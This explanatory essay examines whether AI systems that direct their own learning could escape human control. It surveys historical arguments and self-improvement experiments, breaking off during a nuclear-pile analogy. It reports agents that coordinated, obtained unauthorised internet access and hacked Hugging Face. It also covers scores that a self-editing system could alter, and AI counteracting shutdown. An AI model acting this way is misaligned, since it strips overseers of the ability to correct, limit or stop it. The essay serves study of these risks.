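# Loss of human control when an AI system directs its own capability growth

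## The limits engineers set, and the argument that they can cease to hold

Since the late 1950s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a sufficiently capable system could take over its own development, deciding what it learns and how it changes. Past some threshold, they argue, engineers would no longer set the path along which its abilities grow, and people would lose control of it, meaning they could no longer correct, limit or stop it. When the idea was new, no machine came close to posing this problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a different situation, in which the leading AI companies are trying to automate AI research and development (R&D). Whether people could lose control depends first on what engineers control now.

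### How engineers build and bound a system

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A network gains its abilities through training rather than line-by-line programming. Engineers set up the training process, which adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs score better on some measure. In the first stage, pretraining, they feed the network an enormous quantity of text, and each step changes the weights so that the network predicts the next fragment a little more accurately. Pretraining alone gives the network grammar, factual knowledge and a good deal of programming skill.

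A second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into something that responds usefully to requests. Engineers train the network on worked examples and on people's ratings of its answers. They also have it make many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming task, use a verifier to check them, and strengthen whatever led to the successful ones. A verifier is anything that signals to a learning system whether its attempt succeeded, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge. According to Chan and colleagues, recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this method and on data that AI systems generate.

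People make decisions all along the way, and those decisions bound the system that results. Six of these engineering limits matter for the argument.

The earliest limit is compute, or computing power. Executives decide how much to buy, often years ahead, because the factories and data centres needed for better hardware take time to build. Research leads later divide the supply among large training runs, smaller experiments and the running of finished systems. A large training run can take three months or more. Before it starts, researchers fix the architecture, which sets how many weights the network has, how they connect and how much text it can take in at once. A major change afterwards usually means training again from the beginning.

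Research staff also choose the objective, the measure used to score the system's outputs, for each stage of training. In pretraining, the objective is accurate prediction. In post-training, it combines verifiers' results with ratings that reflect how the company wants the system to behave. Separate teams prepare the training data. They collect and filter text in the months before pretraining, and commission demonstrations and practice tasks during post-training.

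When a model is ready, the company's safety staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and managers use the results to decide whether to release it. These tests protect the public better than they protect the laboratory. Companies first use the systems most relevant to AI research internally, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a system could already be helping to build its successor before it undergoes these tests.

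The sixth limit is access, meaning who may use a running system and what the system can reach, such as the internet, a company's files or its own weights. Engineers and customers set this limit when they deploy the system, and they can tighten it within hours. Chan and colleagues recount an incident in which it failed. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through sequences of actions) a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The argument about self-improvement is that humans would lose control of the choices about training as well as access.

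A system's learning agenda consists of what it learns next, from which data or tasks, and by what measure of success. Self-direction is the degree to which the system, rather than its developers, sets that agenda. It differs from capability, which is what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes, though no single agreed scale exists. A chess program can beat every human player with almost no self-direction, because its developers picked the game and the scoring. A mediocre system could in principle choose all its own exercises, though it might choose poorly.

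### Loops, takeoffs and explosions

In a feedback loop, the output of a process returns to it as an input. Technology has many such loops. For example, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. AI research has its own loop once AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. This is called recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues think the software side of this loop is worth watching because AI systems are rapidly getting better at AI R&D, and because engineers can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, without waiting for anything to be manufactured. This loop may differ from older ones in how much of the work AI systems would do. As they replace people on more tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process. The end point is full automation, when AI systems can do all AI R&D without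 people.

What counts as recursive self-improvement is a matter of taste. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term as broadly as possible. He applies it whether people still do nearly all the work or AI does everything, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains keep accelerating or soon fade. In that sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, which says that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. These figures don't show who decides what the next model should learn.

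Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years.

"Intelligence explosion" is the most famous of these terms and the least settled. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself, at any speed, until it vastly outperforms humans. Thorstad attacks a much stronger version, in which growth in general intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and human history has passed a radical break. Other authors mean growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, at least in the mathematical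 model. Ord calls this singular growth and distinguishes it from growth that outruns every exponential curve but never becomes infinite in finite time.

These differences are large in practice. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most people would find that astonishing, but it would be too slow to count as an explosion for most authors in this literature. Someone can therefore consistently believe in one sort of explosion and reject another. The definition from Chan and colleagues is probably the most practical, because outside observers with access to a company's records could tell whether it had been met.

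### From Good's machine to Schmidt's warning

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the central idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then "clearly occur". He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

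Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route that started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", by which he meant one far faster than any before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In a less famous note on machine learning in the same chapter, Good asks when a machine should reinforce itself, that is, strengthen its own habits without a teacher's verdict, which is already a question about who decides what the machine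 learns.

In a widely quoted passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good did not claim to know what would happen after that. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

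Good's passage contains no explicit threshold, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises him as saying that AI beyond some threshold level would snowball.

Good's explosion begins with a machine already better than any human, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at that institute when it was still the Singularity Institute, proposed starting with a "seed AI", which need not be very intelligent at first so long as its makers have designed it to improve itself. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI, credits him with coining the term and describes a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Accounts usually date the term to 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) took as its default scenario a single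 seed AI that becomes superintelligent in an extremely rapid takeoff. The term is probably a little older, since *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) already proposed a seed AI that would enhance itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next".

A seed AI of that kind would work on readable source code. Most of what a present-day system can do resides in its weights, which nobody can edit like a program, so to improve itself it would mostly have to take over its learning agenda by choosing its data, tasks and training methods. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, described this danger to ABC News in December 2024. "Eventually you say to the computer, 'Learn everything and do everything,'" he said (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). He called that a dangerous point, and said that when a system can improve itself,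 people need to think seriously about unplugging it.

A year later, Schmidt said at Harvard that recursive self-improvement "is when it's learning on its own", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. He said this was not yet happening, because at present "you have to tell it to learn", but he expected that to change within four years. Somebody would have to say when things had gone too far, and there was no agreement on where that point lies. Schmidt's definition is far narrower than Ord's, so he can say that recursive self-improvement has not started while others count it as under way.

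A forum user named Nikola posted an extract from another Harvard talk, in which Schmidt said that people are safe "as long as the system isn't busy learning on its own". He then imagined an evil person who orders a computer to learn everything, as hard as it can, starting now. The computer learns French, science and politics. It also learns about electricity, finds that it needs it, decides to get more, and hacks into a hospital to take it. A person does give an order in this story, but the order doesn't specify a subject, a measure of success or a stopping point, so the computer supplies all three.

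### The argument in six premises

Good's threshold is a level of ability. Schmidt's is a change in who directs the learning. The full argument needs both, and no single author has set it down whole. Put together from its parts, it runs:

1. An AI system can choose its own learning tasks, and changes to itself, well enough to improve.
2. Past some point, the system's own choices drive most of its improvement.
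3. Each gain makes the next gain come sooner or makes it larger.
4. Outside inputs, such as compute and experiments, do not slow the growth to a pace that people can follow.
5. The system goes on improving itself, either from its own goals or on instruction.
6. Past the threshold, the limits that engineers set no longer hold.

Conclusion: people lose control of the trajectory of the system's capabilities.

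The first premise concerns a system's skill at seeing which problem would teach it most. A system might lack this skill and still solve very hard problems that people set for it. The second premise is that the system's own choices come to account for most of its improvement. Bostrom calls the point where this happens the crossover. A system could satisfy the first premise for years without satisfying the second if human researchers kept contributing more to its improvement than it did.

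Both of these are compatible with slow progress, and even with progress that dies away. Acceleration comes only with premise 3, which holds if each gain makes possible enough additional research to more than offset the rising difficulty of the next one. Chan and colleagues list several limits outside this loop that a cleverer system does not automatically overcome, among them compute for experiments, data from the world, and training runs that take months. Premise 4 is only that, even with all these limits in place, growth would still be too fast for people to keep up with.

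Premise 5 is also needed because a system that can improve itself might not do so. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not design a better one to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. A system ordered to learn everything, like Schmidt's computer, would not need ambitions of its own to improve.

Premise 6 turns a claim about speed into a claim about control. Without it, the earlier premises could all be true of a system that grows quickly inside a sealed data centre whose power supply people can cut. Schmidt's remedy of unplugging the machine works only if people can still do so, and Confino reports him saying that they must make sure the AI cannot counteract a shutdown. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought the cautious course was to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force, and to rely on giving it good aims. He hoped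 that such an AI would see humanity safely through, even though it would be far beyond human power to restrain. The conclusion is therefore only that people would no longer be the ones who decide, whether the outcome is good or bad.

Good's "unquestionably" looks hasty given these premises. The first premise, or most of it, follows from his definition, because a machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at designing machines. Strictly, though, this shows only that the machine could design better machines than people could, not that it could design one better than itself. Premise 3 adds that this better machine could make a comparable improvement just as quickly. Good also goes from what the machine "could" do to what "would" happen, which assumes premises 4 and 5. He left premise 6 open by making control depend on the machine being docile.

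Good was more careful elsewhere. In the 1965 paper he called it only "fairly probable" that a machine of ordinary human intellect could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. In 1962, two pages after his first "unquestionably", he conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it only "odds on" that it did not.

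## Systems that choose what they learn

Premise 1 requires a far less capable system than Good's ultraintelligent machine. A system much weaker than its engineers would satisfy it by choosing its own exercises, or how to modify itself, and improving as a result. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that do some of this, so the premise can now be checked against experiments.

A learning agenda comes down to five decisions:

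1. Which tasks the system practises.
2. Which data it learns from.
3. What counts as success.
4. How the system changes in response, through new weights or new program code.
5. How much compute the learning gets.

How self-directed a system is depends on how many of these decisions it makes and how much freedom it has in each. A system that picks exercises from a short list is less self-directed than one that can invent any exercise.

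Game-playing programs have generated their own exercises for decades. TD-Gammon, which *SPADE* (2026) lists among the ancestors of current methods, learned backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero later became superhuman at chess and Go in much the same way. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the exercises get harder at a suitable pace without anyone planning them. Engineers still made the remaining decisions, including how the learning algorithm worked, and the rules of the game determined the winner.

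### Setting its own problems

Chess has clear rules and a definite result, which most subjects lack. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used short computer programs to provide something comparable for general reasoning. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a language model that plays two parts. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As solver, the same model is given part of this information and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The computer then runs code again to check the answer.

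A proposed problem counts only if its program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. The proposer then earns a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or zero if every attempt fails. A problem that the solver gets right one time in ten therefore earns 0.9, and one that it gets right nine times in ten earns 0.1. This pushes the proposer towards problems just within the solver's reach, which get harder as the solver improves.

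Zhao and colleagues tried this on a seven-billion-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had extra training in code. They tested it on human-written problems not used in the self-play. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model in their comparison, which had practised on 57,000 human-collected problems. This lead depends on averaging the coding and mathematics scores, because several models that had practised on human-collected mathematics problems did better at mathematics, scoring up to 45.8%. On a model from Meta's Llama family, self-set problems added 3.2 points and human-collected ones added 4.5.

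One of the comparisons isolates the skill of choosing well, which Premise 1 is about. On the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, full training raised the combined average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and did not reward the proposer for setting useful problems, the average still reached 45.4%. Most of the gain apparently came from a steady supply of valid problems with reliable answers, and only 1.4 points came from learning which problems to set. The proposer normally saw examples of its earlier problems and was told to write different ones. Variety mattered more than learning which problems to set, since the average was only 43.8% without those examples.

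The model chose its own practice problems, which were also its training data. The engineers set the three kinds of problem, the reward formulas, the checking software, the training method and the length of the run. The "zero" in the paper's title refers only to this stage, because the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human text. A Llama run produced a stray passage about wanting to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage is poor evidence of a lasting aim, but Zhao and colleagues took such passages as a sign that models that set their own practice still need human oversight.

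Later systems apply the method to longer tasks. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a model invents its own tasks in software environments, including tasks that span several applications, without human-written training tasks, demonstrations or reward labels. Its developers still set up the rule that checks the results in each environment. According to *Skill Self-Play* (2026), unguided task generation often degenerates into badly posed problems or repeated templates, so its system guides the proposer with a growing library of skills.

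### Writing its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, an attempt to teach a language model to rewrite new information into a form that is easier to learn from, as students do with lecture notes. SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads something new, writes training material about it, and goes through a small weight update on that material. In the outer loop, the updated model is tested, and further training teaches it to write more of whatever material led to better results.

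The main experiment tested how well a Qwen model learned facts from a short passage. The model read the passage, trained on it, and then answered questions without seeing it. It got 32.7% right before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When it also trained on a list of implications it had written, it got 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, its own notes raised this to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. The outer loop helped less when the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, raising the score from 41.0% to 43.8%.

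A smaller experiment gave the model some control over the update itself. For each of several visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, a Llama model with one billion weights chose how to make extra training examples from the worked ones, for instance by rotating or reflecting them. It also set the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of passes through the data. These choices led to correct answers 20% of the time at first and 72.5% after the outer loop. Settings designed by people reached 100%, though the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve under the best settings. A model can evidently learn to configure its own training, but the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, which is too few to show how widely this works.

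SEAL thus makes the decision about data and, in the puzzle experiment, part of the decision about updates. People chose the passages and supplied the questions used to judge its notes. Zweiger and colleagues regard the need for questions as an obstacle, because most text comes without them, and suggest that the model could write its own while it can still see the text. They also found that the model gradually forgot old passages as it updated itself on new ones. Any system that directed its own learning for months would need a way to prevent this.

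### Rewriting its own code

A system can also improve without changing its weights. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which gives the model its tools, its instructions and a way of working. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own surrounding program. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs aren't feasible for real systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine judges each change by testing it.

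The process starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each round, a fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts the tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents mattered. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, and the search made less progress when it could build only on its latest version.

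After 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full version of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started to make several attempts at a task and select the best. The gains on each benchmark carried over to the other, which suggests that the search, though guided by benchmark scores, did not mainly find tricks for those benchmarks. The gains also carried over to other models. With a newer Claude model from Anthropic in place of the original one, the evolved program raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%.

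The engineers kept control over much of the process. They froze the language model, chose the benchmarks, wrote the rule for picking parent agents and fixed the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they leave this to later work, partly because of the compute required. Even without training a new model, a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

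Agents also could not alter the handwritten instruction that told the parent how to analyse its failures and come up with an improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved this step into the program that the system can edit. A hyperagent has one part that does tasks and another, the meta agent, that rewrites both. The meta agent's initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. Without being prompted to, hyperagents built a tracker for their scores and a memory for recording what had worked, what had gone wrong and what to try next.

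Some of the resulting gains are smaller than they look. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper, accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%. But the starting agent scored zero because its answers had the wrong format, and a coin toss would get half right. An existing AI reviewer designed by people scored 63%, which is a more informative comparison. In designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, while a standard reward scored 0.348. A version of the older system that people had adapted by hand to these two tasks did somewhat worse than the hyperagents on both, but the differences were not statistically significant.

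Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents. They took meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and had them produce agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best graders had a median accuracy of 63%, while those from the original meta agent were still at zero. Carrying over only the meta agent gave almost the whole benefit, while carrying over only the part that does tasks gave little. So the system had learned something general about making improvements. However, this was more of a head start than an acceleration. When hyperagents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, those with the head start reached 64% and those without it 61%, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating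 improvement.

Among these four systems, the five decisions fall as follows:

| System | Tasks | Data | Success | Update | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | System, within three types | System | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers |
| SEAL | Engineers | System, from supplied material | Engineers | Engineers, except for some settings in the puzzles | Engineers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Engineers | Engineers, plus logs of its own attempts | Engineers | System rewrites its code; weights frozen | Engineers |
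| Hyperagents | Engineers | Engineers, plus records it decides to keep | Engineers | System rewrites its code and its way of rewriting; weights frozen | Engineers |

Newer systems related to the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly refine the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it, judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a forecast of a change's outcome, so a hyperagent can revise the change before testing it. The method still uses a finite set of tasks and an evaluation procedure fixed in advance. Similarly, in robotics, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) observes that the procedure for producing and selecting changes usually stays fixed, and that its quality then limits how far the robot can improve.

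In 2015 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, proposed a scale that helps classify these results, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the system's ability to improve itself, so gains could compound without an obvious limit. According to that paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. Hyperagents arguably reach it in part, since their meta agents did get better at producing improvements, but only once and by a bounded amount.

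### How a system can tell that it has improved

Engineers kept the decision about success in all four systems, and there is a technical reason for them to be careful with it. Suppose that a model answers a problem correctly with probability p. A verifier accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. If the model then trains only on accepted answers, the share of correct answers in its training material is

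pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a model is right 30% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, 79% of the accepted answers are correct, so the model can learn from material much better than its average output. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 39%. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the figure is 30%, the same as without a verifier, and there is nothing to learn. The problem can also get worse over time, because training strengthens any type of wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

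This is why so much of the progress has been in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers easily and almost perfectly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that every category of method it covers "lives or dies by the reliability of its improvement signal". Outside those subjects, a common approach is to let a model judge its own work. This assumes that the model is better at judging answers than at producing them, just as a person can check a completed sudoku they could not have solved. If so, the model can use its judgement to improve its answers. The assumption is plausible for many tasks, but it cannot hold without limit. Zweiger and colleagues note that judging is often easier than generating, but that methods relying on this are still limited by the model's current ability to judge.

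Some systems have the model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct, rather than judging each answer. *SPADE* describes one in which the proposer earns its reward for problems that the solver sometimes but not always solves, as measured by this majority vote. The method assumes that correct answers will match each other and wrong ones will vary. When a model has a systematic misconception, its wrong answers also match, and training on the majority answer strengthens the misconception.

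In *J-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model sets problems, another solves them and a third judges the solutions. The judge trains alongside the other two so that its ability does not limit how much they can improve. The difficulty is then in training the judge. Its training has to reward accuracy, and if all its material comes from the same family of models, it may share their blind spots.

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse. According to *G-Zero* (2026), which itself trains a model without an outside verifier, unconstrained training of this kind risks model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety over successive generations. If something appears once in every thousand of a model's outputs, there is a 37% chance that a sample of a thousand outputs will not contain it. A successor trained only on that sample will never produce it, and neither will any later generation.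 This calculation assumes that each generation learns only from the unfiltered output of the one before it. None of the four systems works that way. The Absolute Zero Reasoner learns from the results of running real code, SEAL from new passages, and the archive-based agents from test results. Model collapse is therefore more a reason to give self-directed learning information from outside the model than a reason to think it cannot work.

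### Limits that follow from theory

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is limited by the requirement that it prove a change to itself is an improvement before making it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that such a machine needs complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems restrict what it can prove, since any sufficiently rich formal system contains true statements it cannot prove. A system that accepts changes based on tests avoids this limit but sometimes accepts a bad change.

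*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concerns how well a self-modifying system can generalise, meaning how well it does on examples it has not seen. In the standard theory of learning, a family of models has a capacity d, which measures how wide a range of patterns the family can fit. To get within ε of the best model in the family with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of examples on the order of

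(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

More capacity therefore requires more data. Suppose a system can change its own design, and accepts any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility, the quantity it tries to increase. Adding capacity may well do this, for example by letting the system fit its current data more closely. If nothing stops the capacity from growing, no fixed number of examples is enough, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) states that the guarantee holds only if there is a common limit on the capacity of all the models the system could turn itself into.

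This is a real warning about short-sighted self-modification, but it concerns only what can be guaranteed. The theory covers supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer, and it requires the learner to succeed whatever the source of the examples. Large neural networks routinely generalise well where bounds of this type give no useful guarantee. A self-modifying system could do the same, although its engineers would have no theorem showing that it will.

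*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines which problems a self-modifying system could solve given unlimited time. If the whole process is computable, including every change the system makes to its own interpreter and evaluator, then no amount of rewriting lets the system solve a problem that no computer program can solve. This limit is firm but has little practical bearing, because a system subject to it could still outdo people at every task they care about. The paper explicitly leaves open how much useful AI development can be automated and how fast practical capability can grow.

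Mathematical models of self-modification also tend to treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) assumes that an agent's changes to itself cannot affect what it perceives, which is reasonable as long as the agent's internals remain intact. But an agent that edits files on a computer might be able to reach the files that compute its score. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator and the test data out of the hyperagents' reach partly for this reason, since a system that can edit its own scores can raise them more easily that way than by improving.

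### Success by whose measure?

A sceptic can object that none of these systems really directs its own learning, because people chose each system's measure of success. The Absolute Zero Reasoner sets its own problems, but people decided that the problems would be about Python programs and that running the code would determine the correct answers. Hyperagents can rewrite how they improve, but people still choose the tasks that measure improvement. On this view, engineers have handed over the details of learning but still set its direction, and progress would stop once a system had learned everything its measure can detect. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a related possibility, that self-improvement fizzles out because feedback and evaluation of the required quality cannot grow fast enough.

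One reply is that a capable system could build new measures for itself. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and Lane, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In its system, the evaluators evolve together with the agents they evaluate, so the evaluation changes as the agents improve. A grader of mathematical proofs wrote its own marking scheme, beat fixed graders with a third as much search, and led the proof-writing agent to the best average score. But Iacob and colleagues anchored the grader to marks that people had given to Olympiad solutions. Because evaluators tended to favour AI work, they also added an objective to find reviewers that were equally strict with AI and human work. The system therefore found better ways to measure a standard that people had supplied, and people decided that the bias was a fault.

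*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) goes further by keeping scores on the final tasks out of the loop. The agent looks at a short history of its own evolution, proposes several changes and carries them out in parallel. It combines the results of the versions that pass a first gate, and the combined version replaces the current one only if it passes a second gate. Without those scores, the agent has more influence over which changes count as promising, but the published procedure contains no step that alters the gates.

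The other reply is that a system could measure its performance against the world. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the web, formal mathematics, simulators or physical reality could replace their code executor. If a system predicts the result of an experiment and then observes it, nobody has to write an answer key. This reply is sound in principle, since human scientists learn in the same way, but it has had little testing so far. Feedback from the physical world is also slower than feedback from a code executor, and it shows whether a prediction was right without showing which predictions were worth making.

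The sceptic's description fits the evidence so far. In every one of these experiments, people supplied the standard or fixed the conditions under which a change could survive. But the description is weaker as a general argument. *Hyperagents* notes that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. People have fixed boundaries too, since they did not choose to find hunger unpleasant. If self-direction required a standard with no outside source, nothing would be self-directed. It is more useful to ask how much the standard leaves open, which ranges from very little for a set of fifty programming tasks to almost everything for an order to learn everything, like the one in Schmidt's story.

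No published experiment has tested a standard as broad as that. The evidence for premise 1 is good where a reliable check exists and is easy to run. In those cases, systems already choose problems, data and changes to their own code well enough to improve, although most of the benefit seems to come from the check rather than from the quality of the choices. Where no such check exists, the premise rests on the expectation that more capable systems will be able to build one. That expectation is reasonable, since designing tests is ordinary research work and AI systems are doing a growing share of such work.

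## The threshold: when a system drives most of its own improvement

Premise 2 is that past some point, a system's own choices account for most of its improvement. Writers have had at least three different points in mind, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### Crossover, full automation and acceleration

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines crossover as the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by work that others do on it. Crossover depends on who contributes more, whereas full automation requires that no one else is needed, so a single essential job that only people can do is enough to delay it. Self-sustaining acceleration begins when AI systems can keep speeding up progress with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard it as a necessary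 condition for the kind of intelligence explosion they discuss.

Bostrom relates the speed of improvement to two quantities:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out his reasoning in ten steps and labels the formula relating these two quantities "true by definition". The formula therefore cannot show that improvement will speed up, which depends on how the two quantities change.

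Suppose that engineers supply 100 units of effort throughout, while the system's own contribution rises from 20 units to 100 and then to 500. Crossover comes at 100, when the two are equal. What happens to the rate of improvement depends on recalcitrance:

| | Before crossover | At crossover | After crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' effort | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| System's effort | 20 | 100 | 500 |
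| System's share of the total | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Rate if recalcitrance stays at 12 | 10 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Rate if recalcitrance rises in step with effort (12, 20, 60) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rate if recalcitrance rises faster than effort (12, 25, 100) | 10 | 8 | 6 |

When recalcitrance rises in step with effort, the system passes crossover and ends up doing five-sixths of the work, yet progress is no faster than at the start. Without the system's help, the engineers would by then manage a rate of only 1.7. But a plot of the system's abilities over time would be a straight line, with nothing to mark the crossover.

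Acceleration can also begin before crossover. If the system's effort doubles from 20 to 40 while recalcitrance rises from 12 to 13, the rate of improvement rises from 10 to 10.8, although the system is doing less than a third of the work. A system that does 83% of the work hasn't reached full automation if the remaining 17% includes something indispensable. Even after full automation, improvement may be slowing down if each discovery makes the next one much harder.

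Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two stages. Human-level AI would first attract money and researchers. After crossover, when the system drives most of its own improvement, it would add its own growing efforts. He also thought that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low. A system might lack only one key insight, and once it had that, it could improve quickly by reading the internet or running on more hardware. He concluded that going from human level to far beyond it would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

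A comment in the reading group asked why these easy gains would still be available when a system reached human level. The objection has held up, since present-day systems were pretrained on enormous quantities of text, using a great deal of hardware, well before they could do much AI research. The case for a rapid transition therefore rests mainly on optimization power, and on whether the system's own contribution can grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

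### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is about acceleration rather than crossover. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) tells the story of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

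On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod a little at a time. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. Then they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction after 28 minutes. The pile's k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, was then 1.0006. Yudkowsky draws the lesson that a pile with a k of 0.9994 is almost the same object but behaves completely differently. There, one neutron starts a chain that produces on average 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, neutrons before it dies out. At 1.0006, the average chain keeps growing until something outside it intervenes.

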